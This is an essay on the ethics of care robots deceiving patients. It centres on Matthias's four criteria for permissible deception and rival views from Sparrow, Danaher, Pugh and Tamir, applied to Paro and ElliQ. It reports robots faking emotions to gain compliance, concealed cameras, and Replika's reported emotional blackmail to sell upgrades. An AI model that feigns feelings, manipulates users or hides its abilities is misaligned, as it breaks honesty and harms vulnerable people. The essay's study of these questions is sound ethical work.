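# Andreas Matthias on when robots in health care may deceive patients

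## Care robots and the question Matthias asked

Care robots assist, monitor or keep company with patients, older people or others who need care. Some fetch trays or help to lift people out of bed. The argument about deception mostly concerns the ones that keep people company, such as furry animals, small humanoids and talking tabletop devices. Their makers want people to respond to them socially. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, found 34 randomized trials of care robots with some social interaction, a criterion that ruled out surgical robots and plain exoskeletons. The trials had 2,476 participants in 17 countries.

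People often overestimate how much care robots understand or feel. In 2015 the philosopher Andreas Matthias asked whether a maker does wrong by misleading users about this, and argued that deception is permissible if it meets four criteria.

### Paro and ElliQ

Paro is a robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, 57 centimetres long, with off-white synthetic fur. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) began developing animal-like robots in 1993, using animal therapy as its model. Contact with pets benefits many older people, but hospitals and nursing homes cannot easily admit animals that bite, scratch, set off allergies and carry infections.

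The engineers picked a seal because few people ever encounter one. According to AIST's *Seal-Type Robot "PARO" to Be Marketed with Best Healing Effect* (2004), people know cats and dogs from daily life and find the differences between the real animal and a robot version odd, but they have little to compare a robot seal with. So the design already relied on users' ignorance, though of seals rather than robots.

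The 2004 version of Paro had sensors under its fur for touch, light, sound, temperature and posture, and motors that moved its eyelids, upper body and flippers. Software generated its behaviour from the sensor readings, the time of day and three internal states that AIST describes as corresponding to mood. The current version still responds to stroking and speech by moving its flippers, tilting its head, blinking and making sounds. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) write in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* that, with use, it learns the name its owner gives it and its gestures become more affectionate. The US Food and Drug Administration classes Paro as a medical device.

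ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a robot that interacts with people by talking. It looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen, with a head that lights up and swivels towards the user. It uses a camera and a microphone to detect when someone is in the room, then starts a conversation. It may ask how the user slept, suggest some stretching or mention the morning's pills. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for the company, report in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that many people who had kept one at home for six months or more during early testing considered it a friend. One difficulty they list was explaining to older people what ElliQ was and what it could do.

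Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, interviewed one long-standing ElliQ user, Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who had never heard of AI before the device arrived. Niemiec felt foolish talking to it at first, but then, he said, "it's like you have somebody living with you". He said "like", so he may know perfectly well what the device is and enjoy it anyway.

### What counts as deceiving someone

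Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, so if Niemiec holds no false belief, nobody has deceived him. Philosophers dispute whether the deceiver has to intend this. A lie is a statement made with the intention to deceive. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, take from the philosopher Thomas Carson the further point that a lie, unlike deception, does not have to produce a false belief.

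In the trial by Inoue and colleagues, staff in Japanese group homes for people with dementia put Paro on a table in the day room, announced "PARO is here" and invited the residents to play with it. Neither the announcement nor the invitation is a lie, but a resident who took Paro for a live animal because of its fur and movements would still have a false belief.

A mental model is a user's picture of how a robot works and what it can do. One mental model of Paro, a robot seal, is roughly that the microphone picks up a word, the software matches it to a stored name, and a motor lifts the head. Another is that the seal knows the user and is glad they came. Both lead the user to expect Paro to lift its head, which is probably one reason the second, mistaken model can last so long.

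A person's autonomy is the ability to form their own goals and act on them, but engineers who call a robot autonomous mean only that it operates without someone steering it.

### The problem in Matthias's abstract

Matthias was a computer programmer before he turned to robot ethics, and The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) places him at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. Matthias (2004) made his best-known argument in *The responsibility gap*, that makers cannot bear moral responsibility for learning machines whose behaviour they cannot predict. Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, took up a different complaint against makers, that their robots deceive patients. The article appeared in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* in June 2015 (volume 25, issue 2, pages 169 to 192). This account relies on the abstract and later authors' reports.

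More and more robots interact with people who know little about robotics and are likely to have a wrong mental model of both the machine's inner workings and its abilities. A small error of this kind is harmless enough, like a driver's misunderstanding of how a gearbox works. But the user's model can become so inaccurate that, as Matthias puts it, "one might accuse the robot's manufacturer of deceiving the user". He thinks this is most likely where people naturally exaggerate what a machine can do, as with conversational systems in elder care and toy robots in child care. Matthias asks whether it is morally bad to mislead users about a machine's capabilities, or even to deceive them actively, and if so, why.

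Despite the title, the accusation is against the manufacturer, not the robot. Sometimes it is easy to support because the manufacturer has plainly told customers something false. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, quotes sales material for Sony's robot dog AIBO that called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". AIBO had six programmed "emotions", which it displayed by wagging its tail or changing the colour of its eyes, but it felt none of them.

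Paro and ElliQ are harder cases. AIST's engineers write that Paro has internal states that correspond to mood, and Broadbent and colleagues describe ElliQ as designed to be empathetic. An engineer can read both phrases as descriptions of behaviour, but a lonely person who doesn't know how the software works may well take them literally, even if nobody has made a false statement.

The beliefs in question can be about what a robot can do or what it feels. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot minding a child, and doubt that it could tell whether a child picking up scissors was starting a craft project or about to poke them into a toaster. An adult who trusted it to do so would be badly overestimating it. On feelings, they cite research in which toddlers bonded with a social robot over five months at a day-care centre, and they worry that a child who takes an internet-connected toy for a friend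 will confide in it without realising who else may hear. They also report that Matthias regards a robot that appears to have mental or emotional capabilities it lacks as implicated "in a kind of deception", so his question covers beliefs about feelings too.

All of these are false beliefs about the machine, so the question in the abstract is narrower than the title. A robot might also deceive a confused patient by telling her that her dead husband will be home soon, or by keeping a diagnosis from her. She would then be wrong about her own life rather than about the robot's abilities. An argument for excusing a false belief about what Paro can feel does not automatically apply to these other deceptions.

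Matthias says he reached his answer by analysing trust, autonomy and the way deceptive robot behaviour erodes trust in communication. He concludes that a deception that meets the four criteria is permissible, and in some cases "morally indicated". Doctors call a treatment indicated when the patient's condition calls for it, so the second phrase most naturally means that deceiving the user is sometimes the right thing to do, which is a much stronger claim than that it is permissible.

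### The objection already standing in 2015

Robert Sparrow had given a much stricter answer thirteen years earlier. He was writing about robot pets, which journalists and some researchers were then promoting as company for lonely older people. His argument starts from real pets. People benefit from a dog partly because it has experiences of its own. It needs its owners and is pleased when they come home. A robot dog has no experiences and can only imitate that pleasure.

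Sparrow grants that people may come to love a robot pet. But he argues that they could love it as they love a real pet only if they believed it loved them back. Since most owners know they have bought a robot, he concludes that this mistaken belief must be unconscious. In his view, owners who get much out of a robot pet therefore have to keep up a delusion, which breaches a duty to themselves to see the world as it is.

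Sparrow calls this duty weak. Some self-deception does people good and may even be virtuous, and an owner who dotes on a robot is more foolish than wicked. He judges the makers more harshly. They act unethically if they design a robot so that people will grow attached to it because of false beliefs, and they may do so even if they merely foresee the attachment. He accepts giving an ageing relative a robot dog as a toy, much as one might give a television or a spinning top, provided the giver does not hope, intend or foresee that the relative will treat it as a pet.

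Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, extended the case to robots in any caring role that calls for affection or company. Linda Sparrow was an aged-care consultant, and much of the article is about staffing. They expect nursing homes under financial pressure to replace cleaners and care workers with robots, though these workers are often the only people a frail resident regularly talks to. This concern does not depend on residents misunderstanding the robots.

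On deception itself the emphasis has moved since 2002. The duty to see the world as it is remains, but to fail in it is now a "minor" moral failure, and harm carries most of the weight. People want to be loved and cared for, the authors argue, and not merely to believe that they are. Such wishes are about the world, so an illusion cannot fulfil them. They borrow a test case from the philosopher Robert Nozick: a machine that supplies convincing experiences of a much better life. Most people would refuse to exchange their real life for it, and someone inside it might be happier without being any better off. (In the 2002 version the users are grandparents who believe they are out dancing and skiing while they lie in a drab nursing-home room.)

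By the same reasoning, a robot that cheers someone up through a false belief does not improve that person's life, but harms them. Anyone who provides the robot for that purpose manipulates the person, and Sparrow and Sparrow hold that this violates the Kantian duty to respect others as ends in themselves, even when the aim is the person's own happiness. In a later article on aged care, Sparrow repeated that designing things that encourage the delusion is ethically problematic.

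This argument is serious when people actually hold the false belief, as they sometimes do. One of the care professionals interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* had seen people with dementia mistake pet-shaped or baby-shaped robots for real pets or babies.

It is much less convincing when applied to someone like Niemiec. Sparrow infers the hidden belief from the owner's attachment, so even a sincere denial could not count against it. He does not show that being fond of an object requires any belief about what it feels. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people under no illusion might enjoy a robot, but they compare this to having an interesting view from the window and doubt that it would do lasting good. They also thought that no robot of 2006 could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Niemiec has had his ElliQ for about four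 years, which is evidence against the idea that the novelty must wear off quickly, but does not settle whether he is under an illusion.

Sparrow and Sparrow propose settling the matter by asking older people. They recommend a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample spends an extended period on one issue, questions experts (here both roboticists and their critics) and then votes. For the choice to be fair, voters must compare robots with realistic alternatives, such as better-funded or shorter human care, rather than with having nobody. Sparrow and Sparrow expect that such a poll would reject most of the proposed uses. The poll is a good test for ElliQ but an awkward one for Paro in a dementia ward, because the residents most likely to take the seal for an animal are the least able to weigh up what it is, and could at best have voted years before.

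The disagreement with Matthias is about what makes deception wrong. If a comforting false belief about a companion is itself a harm, setting conditions on when robots may deceive will do little to excuse the people who cause that belief. Matthias instead judges deception by its effects on trust and autonomy, which some deceptions may damage badly and others hardly at all.

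## Matthias's four criteria for permissible deception

Deception can damage both trust and autonomy. One kind of damage that Matthias examines is "the erosion of trust in communicative acts", the things people say or signal to each other. Listeners normally assume these are true unless they have reason to doubt them, and every deception they discover gives them such a reason.

Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, considers how this process applies to robots. Even white lies do some harm, since someone who always praises a partner's outfits is no longer useful as a judge of them, although the partner may trust them as much as ever about other things. Robots could do wider harm, because people who learn that a robot has fooled them may become warier of other people too. Sætra treats this as a possibility that still needs research.

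Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 studies of human-robot interaction (HRI) in which robots deliberately deceived people. Deception reduced trust in some studies and improved engagement or performance in others. The review covered only effects on the people deceived, so it can't show whether distrust spreads beyond them.

### The list

Matthias's abstract mentions four criteria but does not list them. According to Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, the criteria are that a robot's lies should always be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, not lead to harm, and "be transparent in deception". They add that the criteria give no precise strategies for dementia care.

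Sharkey and Sharkey cite Matthias on what counts as deception, and *Socially Assistive Devices in Healthcare* cites him in passing for worries about deception and lost autonomy, but neither cites him for the four criteria. The list therefore rests on one secondhand sentence, with no other account to confirm or correct it. That sentence is not in Matthias's own words, and it uses "lies" where the abstract has the broader "deception".

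According to the abstract, the criteria "must be fulfilled", so a deception that fails even one of them is wrong. It is less clear why some deceptions that meet all four are also "morally indicated". Any deception that meets them already leaves the patient better off, more autonomous and unharmed, so it is hard to see why it would be merely permissible. Perhaps deception is indicated only when no honest alternative would work, but this is a guess.

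It is also odd that none of the four criteria mentions trust, given how much of the analysis concerned it. Trust most likely belongs under transparency, because people who know when and why a robot may mislead them have less reason to doubt it at other times.

### A robot that says it is pleased

In an invented example, not one of Matthias's, a woman with a heart condition lives alone with a talking companion robot. Every morning it says it is pleased to see her and asks whether she will take her tablets. She believes it, wants to please it, and takes tablets she would otherwise often skip.

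The robot has no feelings, so any pleasure it shows is false. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher calls this superficial state deception and distinguishes it from misleading someone about the outside world and from hiding an ability the robot has.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, discuss a very similar case, in which a robot tells a chemotherapy patient it will be very upset if she doesn't take her medicine. They sort machines into four levels by what the machines claim about themselves, from nothing humanlike at level 0 to a self with feelings or desires at level 3. Both medicine robots belong at level 3, which Babel and colleagues would allow only in rare cases, such as matters of life and death.

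They also describe an experiment suggesting that such appeals work. A small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses at the number of jelly beans in a jar. It was significantly more successful when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited the count from its vision system.

The woman's robot seems to meet the best-interests criterion, provided the tablets are right for her. The criterion would exclude a robot that said the same thing to keep her paying a subscription. Babel and colleagues report that Replika, a companion chatbot, has done something similar, using emotional blackmail to prolong conversations and sell upgrades. Mixed motives are harder to judge, since a company may both help her take her tablets and profit from her attachment to the robot. It is also unclear who decides what her interests are. Her doctor may think mainly of her heart, while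 she may care more about not feeling dizzy at choir practice.

**No harm.** A deception that does more harm than good already fails the requirement that it be in the patient's best interests. This criterion adds something if it also rules out harms that the benefits outweigh, or harms to other people. But if it rules out every harm, however slight, very few deceptions will pass. Sparrow and Sparrow count a comforting false belief as a harm in itself. On that view no comforting deception could pass, so Matthias must mean something narrower.

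Sharkey and Sharkey list more ordinary harms that attachment to a robot could cause. The woman might neglect her friends for it, worry about it or follow its bad advice. Her family might visit less because they think she has company. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) adds that overestimating a robot's abilities can lead people to trust it too much and so make worse decisions. She might assume, for example, that such an attentive robot would notice if she took the wrong tablet.

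Makers may not foresee effects like those Sharkey and Sharkey describe in dementia care, where many people given an ordinary toy doll come to believe it is a real baby. Some try to feed it, and some are prepared to give up their own bed so that it can sleep well.

**Increased autonomy.** If Cox and colleagues report this criterion accurately, it is very strict, because the deception must increase the patient's autonomy and not just preserve it. Suppose a nursing-home resident believes Paro is a live seal and is happier for it. Nobody has pressured her into anything, but she is no better able to form goals or act on them, so the deception fails the criterion. A defender of the deception could reply that a calmer resident can do more for herself, but that would have to be true of this particular resident.

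The case is stronger for the woman with the tablets, since they may keep her well enough to go on living at home. In *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, Tamir (2025) says that care robots can support autonomy by helping people stay at home longer. Tamir also warns that deception deprives people of the knowledge they need to make their own choices, including whether to accept care from a robot. The robot could therefore support the woman's autonomy by helping her stay at home but reduce it by deceiving her.

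### How a false belief could increase autonomy

Pugh (2014), in *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, offers a way to weigh these effects against each other. Pugh discusses doctors who give placebos without saying so, and defines a placebo as a treatment that the doctor believes has no direct effect on the patient's condition. The argument parallels Matthias's second criterion but is not known to be its source.

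Pugh starts from two accounts of why deception damages autonomy. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor thinks the problem is a loss of control. If someone shapes a person's information to produce a particular decision, and she doesn't know it, the decision is not really hers. Suzy Killmister thinks instead that false beliefs stop people from achieving what they set out to do. In her example, someone who wants cake goes to the cupboard instead of the fridge by mistake and takes a roll of dog food that looks like a Swiss roll. Nobody has deceived this person, but eating the dog food can't satisfy the desire for cake.

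Pugh tests both accounts with a story. Jim and Becky are running from a beast in the jungle, with Jim ahead, and a ravine lies across their path. Becky can jump five metres, but only if she believes the distance is four metres or less. Jim calls her on a walkie-talkie to tell her how wide the ravine is.

| What Jim does | What happens | Taylor's account | Killmister's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| He dislikes Becky and says that a 3-metre ravine is 6 metres wide | She does not try to jump | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
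| He honestly mistakes a 4.5-metre ravine for a 3-metre one | She jumps too short | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| He knows that the ravine is 5 metres wide but says 4 | She clears it | Not autonomous | Autonomous, as Pugh applies it |

In the last case, which is the important one, Becky wants to survive and can do so only by believing something false. Pugh concludes that Jim's lie helps her autonomy overall, and that Taylor's account is incomplete because it doesn't distinguish replacing a person's goals from serving them. Pugh concedes that Becky loses some local autonomy, meaning control over the means she uses. But she keeps her global autonomy, her ability to pursue the larger goal for which she is jumping.

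Some placebos, Pugh argues, are like this. A patient with irritable bowel syndrome may be in too much pain to have a social life, and a placebo may be the only treatment left. If it works only when the patient takes it for an active drug, then the false belief is necessary for something the patient wants. Pugh accordingly allows a doctor to deceive on two conditions:

- The doctor must intend to serve the patient's goals, and have good reason to believe that the patient would value relief above the truth.
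- The doctor must have good reason to believe that the placebo is necessary for the patient's health.

All this assumes that placebos work best when patients don't know they are taking them. Pugh admits that researchers dispute this, and one study cited against it is a randomized trial of openly given placebos for irritable bowel syndrome, the condition in the example.

Pugh also considers a moral objection from D. Micah Hester and Robert Talisse that a patient might reasonably prefer the truth to relief. Pugh answers that the doctor has to guess either way, because withholding the placebo assumes that the patient prefers the truth. That is correct, but a wrong guess is easier to put right when the patient knows the truth, because a deceived patient can't complain about the choice.

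Unlike a placebo, the heart tablets work whatever the woman believes. The robot's pretence matters only because it gets her to take them, and whether she needs it depends on why she doesn't take them already. If she forgets, an honest reminder would do. If she has decided against them because they make her dizzy, the robot is replacing her goal with her doctor's. Pugh's argument helps only if she wants to be well but can't bring herself to take the tablets, and no honest approach, such as a visit from a nurse, would work. There may well be such people, but a robot that greets every customer the same way doesn't identify them.

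On Killmister's account, the woman may also have a problem that Becky did not. Becky jumps to survive, and she survives. But if the woman takes her tablets partly to please the robot, she has a goal she can't achieve, like the person trying to get cake from dog food. Her health probably matters more to her than pleasing the robot, so Pugh's weighing may still favour the deception even though she loses something.

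### How deception could be transparent

Transparent deception sounds like a contradiction, because if the woman knows that the robot can't be pleased, nobody has deceived her. The sentence in Cox and colleagues doesn't specify who has to know what, or when.

Suppose the robot has to tell the patient about the deception at the time. Babel and colleagues call this level 1, where a machine has humanlike features but keeps reminding people that it is only a machine. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" returns to level 1 if it adds that it was joking and can't really love anything. Some deception may remain even then. Sætra calls it partial deception when people know that a robot is a machine but can't help reacting to it as if it were alive. On this reading, Matthias's criterion would permit partial deception and forbid full deception, in which someone actually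 takes the robot for a person or an animal. That is a sensible rule, but it permits far less than the article's title suggests. It may also defeat the purpose of making robots humanlike. Babel and colleagues cite doubts about whether a robot that denies having any agency can be an effective companion, and Tamir points out that developers make robots humanlike to win patients' trust and compliance.

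A robot could still deceive the woman by saying only true things. Pugh discusses a survey of British family doctors in which about half of those who had prescribed placebos told patients something like "this therapy has helped many other patients". This was true, but Pugh argues that it was still deceptive, because many patients would infer that the treatment was active and the doctors probably wanted them to. A robot that said "I was designed to care about you" would mislead the woman in much the same way. The EU's AI Act requires makers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but she already knows that and is mistaken about what the AI feels.

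Perhaps other people, such as the patient's doctor and family, have to know about the deception. This would rule out secret tricks by the manufacturer and let someone intervene if the deception went wrong. It may be the only practical option for a patient with advanced dementia, but she would still be just as deceived.

The most promising reading is that the woman agrees beforehand. Babel and colleagues want explicit consent at every level, from the user or a guardian, and a clause buried in a user agreement wouldn't count. They suggest a conversation between machine and user covering the aims, the methods the machine may use and the risks, with examples. The woman might agree in January that the robot may express feelings it doesn't have if this helps her with her tablets. By March she may have stopped thinking about the agreement and just enjoy the greeting. Unlike Becky, she would have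 chosen the means herself.

Pugh considers the same solution for placebos and reports a problem that the legal scholar Adam Kolber noticed. Patients who know that any treatment might be a placebo will expect less from all their treatments, including active drugs, which also depend partly on expectation. Similarly, once the woman has agreed to let the robot tell her some untruths, she may begin to doubt it when it says she has already taken the blue tablet. She might doubt it less if the agreement covered only untruths about the robot's feelings, and never facts about her medicine.

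The criteria of increased autonomy and transparency are hard to meet together. Pugh excuses a deception only when the patient needs the false belief to get what she wants, and the more she needs it, the more she loses by learning the truth. Advance consent solves this problem only for a patient who can agree to be deceived and still believe the falsehood later.

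## Stricter and more permissive views of robot deception

Few authors who write about deceptive robots answer Matthias directly. Cox and colleagues comment briefly on his four criteria, Sharkey and Sharkey cite his article without discussing the criteria, and neither Danaher nor Tamir cites it. To see where they disagree with Matthias, one has to apply their rules and his criteria to the same robot. Matthias is often stricter.

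### Deceiving without meaning to

A British retreat on robot ethics produced five principles for robotics. Under the fourth, designers should not exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them, and should make it plain that a robot is a machine. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, Sorell and Draper (2017) are sceptical about how this principle applies to care robots.

According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper think that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. Sorell and Draper also require the robot's design to convince people that it is a real human or animal. The robot seal Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal, so Sorell and Draper conclude that its use involves no deception. Even when a robot does deceive, they think this is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's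 own benefit.

There is a good case for this view, since people normally treat deceiving as something a person does and can be blamed for, and a care worker who puts Paro on a table hoping to cheer up the residents doesn't seem to have deceived them. But the high bar gives odd results. If a company designed a robot dog to convince its owner that it had real emotions, as Sony's sales material claimed of AIBO, the owner would still know that it wasn't a live dog, so on this view nobody would have deceived her.

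Sharkey and Sharkey focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. They draw on the philosopher Sissela Bok, for whom a lie has to be intentional but a deception does not. Someone who passes on false information in good faith hasn't lied, but the listener is still deceived. In one of their examples, birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of the monarch, which they know to be inedible. The butterfly deceives the birds without intending to. They also count people with dementia who mistake toy dolls for babies as deceived, although the manufacturers only meant to sell toys to children.

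These examples show that the word "deception" can cover unintended cases, but not that anyone in them has done wrong, which Sharkey and Sharkey don't claim. They treat whether a deception is wrong as a separate question and answer it by looking at the harm. They consider intention again when they ask who is responsible. They report Matthias's view that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives, because it lacks the corresponding mental state, and that such a deception can be "foreseen but not intended". Matthias therefore seems to agree with them about intention.

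Sharkey and Sharkey use the distinction between intending and foreseeing to assign blame, although philosophers often use it to excuse people for side effects. The makers of a robot pet may have wanted only to amuse children, but they should have foreseen that some children would think it was alive.

Schuster (2016), in *Der Einsatz von Therapierobotern bei Demenzbetroffenen. Eine Täuschung?*, asks whether giving animal-like robots to people with dementia is deception. On the traditional definition, the deceiver must cause a false belief and intend to do so. Schuster doubts that either condition holds. A person with severe dementia may forget a statement within seconds, so she may have only a momentary false impression of the robot. Carers use the robot to make contact with her or ease her loneliness, so the false impression is at most a by-product.

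Schuster argues that if critics loosened the definition to cover these cases, it would cover far too much. Someone who wears a toupee at home would be deceiving a neighbour who happened to look in through the window. Someone who falls silent because she can't think how to help a friend would be deceiving the friend, who takes the silence for lack of interest. If "deception" included such things, calling something a deception would give little reason to think it wrong.

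This is a problem for anyone who objects to deception as such, but much less of one for Sharkey and Sharkey, who object to its harmful effects. The argument about belief also goes too far if it is applied to everyone with dementia. The people who gave up their beds for a doll must have believed something for long enough to act on it. The argument also creates a problem for Matthias, because if robots can't deceive people who can no longer hold beliefs, criteria for permissible deception don't protect those people. Schuster suggests that the robots may still manipulate them, since carers use the robots to influence behaviour, but leaves open whether that would be a good reason to reject the robots.

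Intention matters less in practice than the dispute suggests. A resident who gives up her bed sleeps badly whatever the manufacturer intended. Manufacturers also can't claim ignorance indefinitely. Once a company knows that many users believe its robot loves them, and keeps selling the same design because they like it, it is hard to say whether the company intends that belief or merely foresees it.

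### Feelings, facts and hidden cameras

Danaher sorts deception by what it is about.

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot might mislead a patient about her health to tempt her into treatment she doesn't need.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks, such as pleasure at seeing its user.
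- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability that the robot does have. In an example Danaher takes from legal scholarship, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Danaher says least about external deception, in which a robot misleads someone about the facts. He applies the same standard to robots as to people, who can sometimes have good reason to mislead.

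Danaher claims that superficial state deception is usually not deception. He defends this with a theory called ethical behaviourism, which holds that a robot's outward behaviour is enough to settle how people should treat it. People can't observe a partner's love directly, so they have to judge it by how the partner behaves. Danaher thinks the same standard can apply to a robot even though it has no living brain, because some people lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave more or less like anyone else, and nobody concludes that their feelings are fake. He infers that if a robot behaves consistently and completely as though it cares for someone, that person is justified in believing that it does.

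The behaviour has to be rich enough, though. Painted eyes are no reason to think that a robot can see. A robot that acts affectionately one day and against its user's interests the next may be a false friend. But Danaher regards a robot's affection as unsophisticated rather than false if the robot merely does less than a human friend would.

This argument has a gap. Danaher says that ethical behaviourism is about what people are justified in believing, and takes no position on what robots' mental states really are. But a skilful deception usually produces a belief that is justified and false, as when a good forgery gives the buyer excellent reasons to think it is genuine. So even if the woman with the heart tablets has every reason to believe that her robot is pleased to see her, she may still be wrong, and someone may have deceived her. She could also get other evidence, because the company's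 engineers could tell her why the robot says what it says.

Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, offer a simpler reason for thinking that emotional signals needn't deceive. People respond to a smile or a whimper automatically, before they form any belief about what lies behind it. That may well describe Niemiec and his ElliQ, but the argument doesn't cover people who go on to believe that a real emotion lies behind the signal.

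Danaher objects much more strongly to hidden abilities. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a survey in which most participants also thought that concealing them was unjustifiable. Danaher explains the objection using the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something from a stranger, and thick ones, such as friendship and family. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty, and breaking those duties is betrayal. A company that sells a robot as a friend or carer invites its users into a thick relation. If the robot then secretly works for somebody else, it betrays them in a way that a hidden camera in a car park does not.

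Danaher admits the irony that the argument against hidden cameras depends on the disputed argument about feelings, since the robot can betray a friendship only if the friendship was real. But the cameras would be objectionable even if they betrayed no friendship. A user who falsely believes that the robot is her friend will tell it more and let it see more, so secret recording harms her more.

Matthias's abstract is about users who have a wrong mental model of a machine, so his criteria fit some of Danaher's cases better than others.

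| What the deception is about | Example in care | Danaher's view | Matthias's four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside world | A robot tells a resident that her dead husband will be home soon | The same rules apply as for a human carer | Outside the question in the abstract, though the reported list mentions "lies" without saying what about |
| Feelings or abilities the robot lacks | A robot says it is pleased to see its user | Usually not deception | Covered |
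| Abilities the robot hides | A robot looks away but keeps recording | Deception, and often betrayal | Probably covered, but likely to fail on transparency |

The case of hidden abilities is less certain. The abstract's concern is users who expect too much of a machine, while a user who doesn't suspect a camera expects too little, though her mental model is still wrong.

Tamir unintentionally supplies a good test case by recommending that a robot helping a woman dress should turn its head away, so that she feels comfortable and keeps her dignity. If the robot has another camera in its chest and leaves it on in case she falls, the gesture is hidden state deception. The deception could still be in her best interests, since detecting a fall early might help her go on living at home. Only transparency clearly counts against it. Her agreeing to the second camera beforehand would meet that objection,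 but she would then know about the camera, so little deception would remain.

On feelings, however, Danaher is more permissive than Matthias. If Danaher is right, a robot usually needs no special permission to say it is pleased, and Matthias's four criteria are unnecessary in the cases his abstract describes.

### Whether a benefit is enough

Other authors accept that robots deceive people and think that the benefits can justify it. The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell defend this view in their 2017 chapter *White Lies and Silver Tongues*. As Danaher explains their argument, conversations have standing norms, which usually include telling the truth, but sometimes politeness matters more. If a friend asks what you thought of his poem, you might say that he must have put a lot of work into it. That answer is evasive, but it stays within the norms of polite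 conversation. Deception begins when a speaker breaks the norms to serve some further goal.

On this account a true statement can deceive, for instance if a speaker uses it to distract someone from the point. Isaac and Bridewell also think that the further goal sometimes matters more than the norm, so they would let robots deceive for the greater good, which includes getting along smoothly with people. Most people judge one another this way. Someone who was never tactful and never kept anything back would be very hard to live with, and the same might be true of a household robot.

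Matthias's criteria are far more restrictive than this. Suppose a resident shows a robot her watercolour and it says the painting is lovely, although it has no way of judging paintings. The compliment pleases her and does no harm. Isaac and Bridewell could easily allow it, but it fails Matthias's criterion of increased autonomy, as most white lies would.

A deception may also serve the greater good by benefiting someone other than the patient. Suppose the home has cancelled the hairdresser to save money, and the robot tells the residents that she is ill, which spares the staff an unpleasant afternoon. A rule that adds up everyone's benefits might permit this lie. Matthias's rule would not, because it requires a deception to serve the patient's best interests, and it is clearly the better rule here. Danaher raises a useful question for such cases, which is whose motives the robot's signals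 really serve. The question is named after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man.

Tamir proposes a rule that lies between these positions. It is part of an "ethics of techno-care", a set of principles for humanlike care robots that draws on medical ethics, AI ethics and the ethics of care, a moral theory centred on caring relationships. Tamir thinks the last of these can't simply be applied to robots, because it assumes that the carer is a human being who can be motivated to care. It also treats deception as unethical. Tamir would instead allow "minimally-necessary deception", which has to meet two conditions:

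- The deception is necessary for the person's health or well-being, and goes no further than that requires.
- It does no greater harm to her dignity and autonomy than "those envisaged by human caregivers".

The second condition is worded unclearly and may refer to the harms that human carers would cause. If so, the standard would fall as human care got worse, and a robot could deceive people most freely in the worst nursing homes.

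Tamir also wants people to know that their carer is a machine, and to consent to it after hearing about the alternatives. If someone can't consent, a representative should decide according to that person's known wishes and values. So the deception Tamir permits would mostly concern what the robot feels, not whether it is a robot.

Tamir's rule is stricter than Matthias's four criteria about necessity but looser about almost everything else. Letting a resident believe that Paro is a live seal fails Matthias's autonomy criterion even if it makes her happier. It might pass Tamir's test if nothing honest would comfort her equally well and a representative had agreed. If a volunteer with a real dog would do just as much good, the deception is unnecessary and fails Tamir's test. Matthias's criteria, as reported, don't require anyone to look for an honest alternative.

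Tamir notices a difficulty with consent that also applies to Matthias's view. To consent freely to a deceptive robot, a patient has to understand that it is deceptive. This may take more mental capacity than usual, although some ethicists think that patients need less capacity to consent to low-risk treatments, and a companion robot looks low-risk. A patient who understands the deception may also stop trusting the robot, which would prevent it from serving its purpose.

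### Paternalism on both sides

Allen Coin and Veljko Dubljević argue that some critics of care robots are paternalistic towards older people. According to Tamir, they also see robots as a way to help people live independently at home for longer.

The complaint is fair against Sparrow, whose argument leaves owners of robot pets no way to deny that they are deluded. It also has some force against Sharkey and Sharkey, who would prohibit robots by default in sensitive uses, including those involving babies, young children and vulnerable older people. Older people, unlike babies, may have strong views about robots.

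Sorell and Draper (2014) avoid this mistake in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*. They write about frail people who live alone and still have the capacity to decide for themselves, and they give autonomy priority among the purposes a care robot should serve. On their approach, Niemiec is entitled to his ElliQ even if philosophers object to it.

However, none of this justifies deceiving anyone. Misleading a competent adult for her own good is highly paternalistic. If older people should decide for themselves whether they want a robot's company, they need to know what the robot is and what it does, so the complaint supports giving them accurate information along with the robot. Matthias's criterion of increased autonomy may be meant to answer this worry about paternalism, but it can do so only if the person being deceived has some say in what counts as an increase.

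### Harm to people who never meet the robot

The remaining disagreement is over whose harm counts. As Cox and colleagues report them, the criteria require that a deception not lead to harm, but don't specify harm to whom. Sharkey and Sharkey say that harm to society can make a deception wrong, even if everyone involved meant well.

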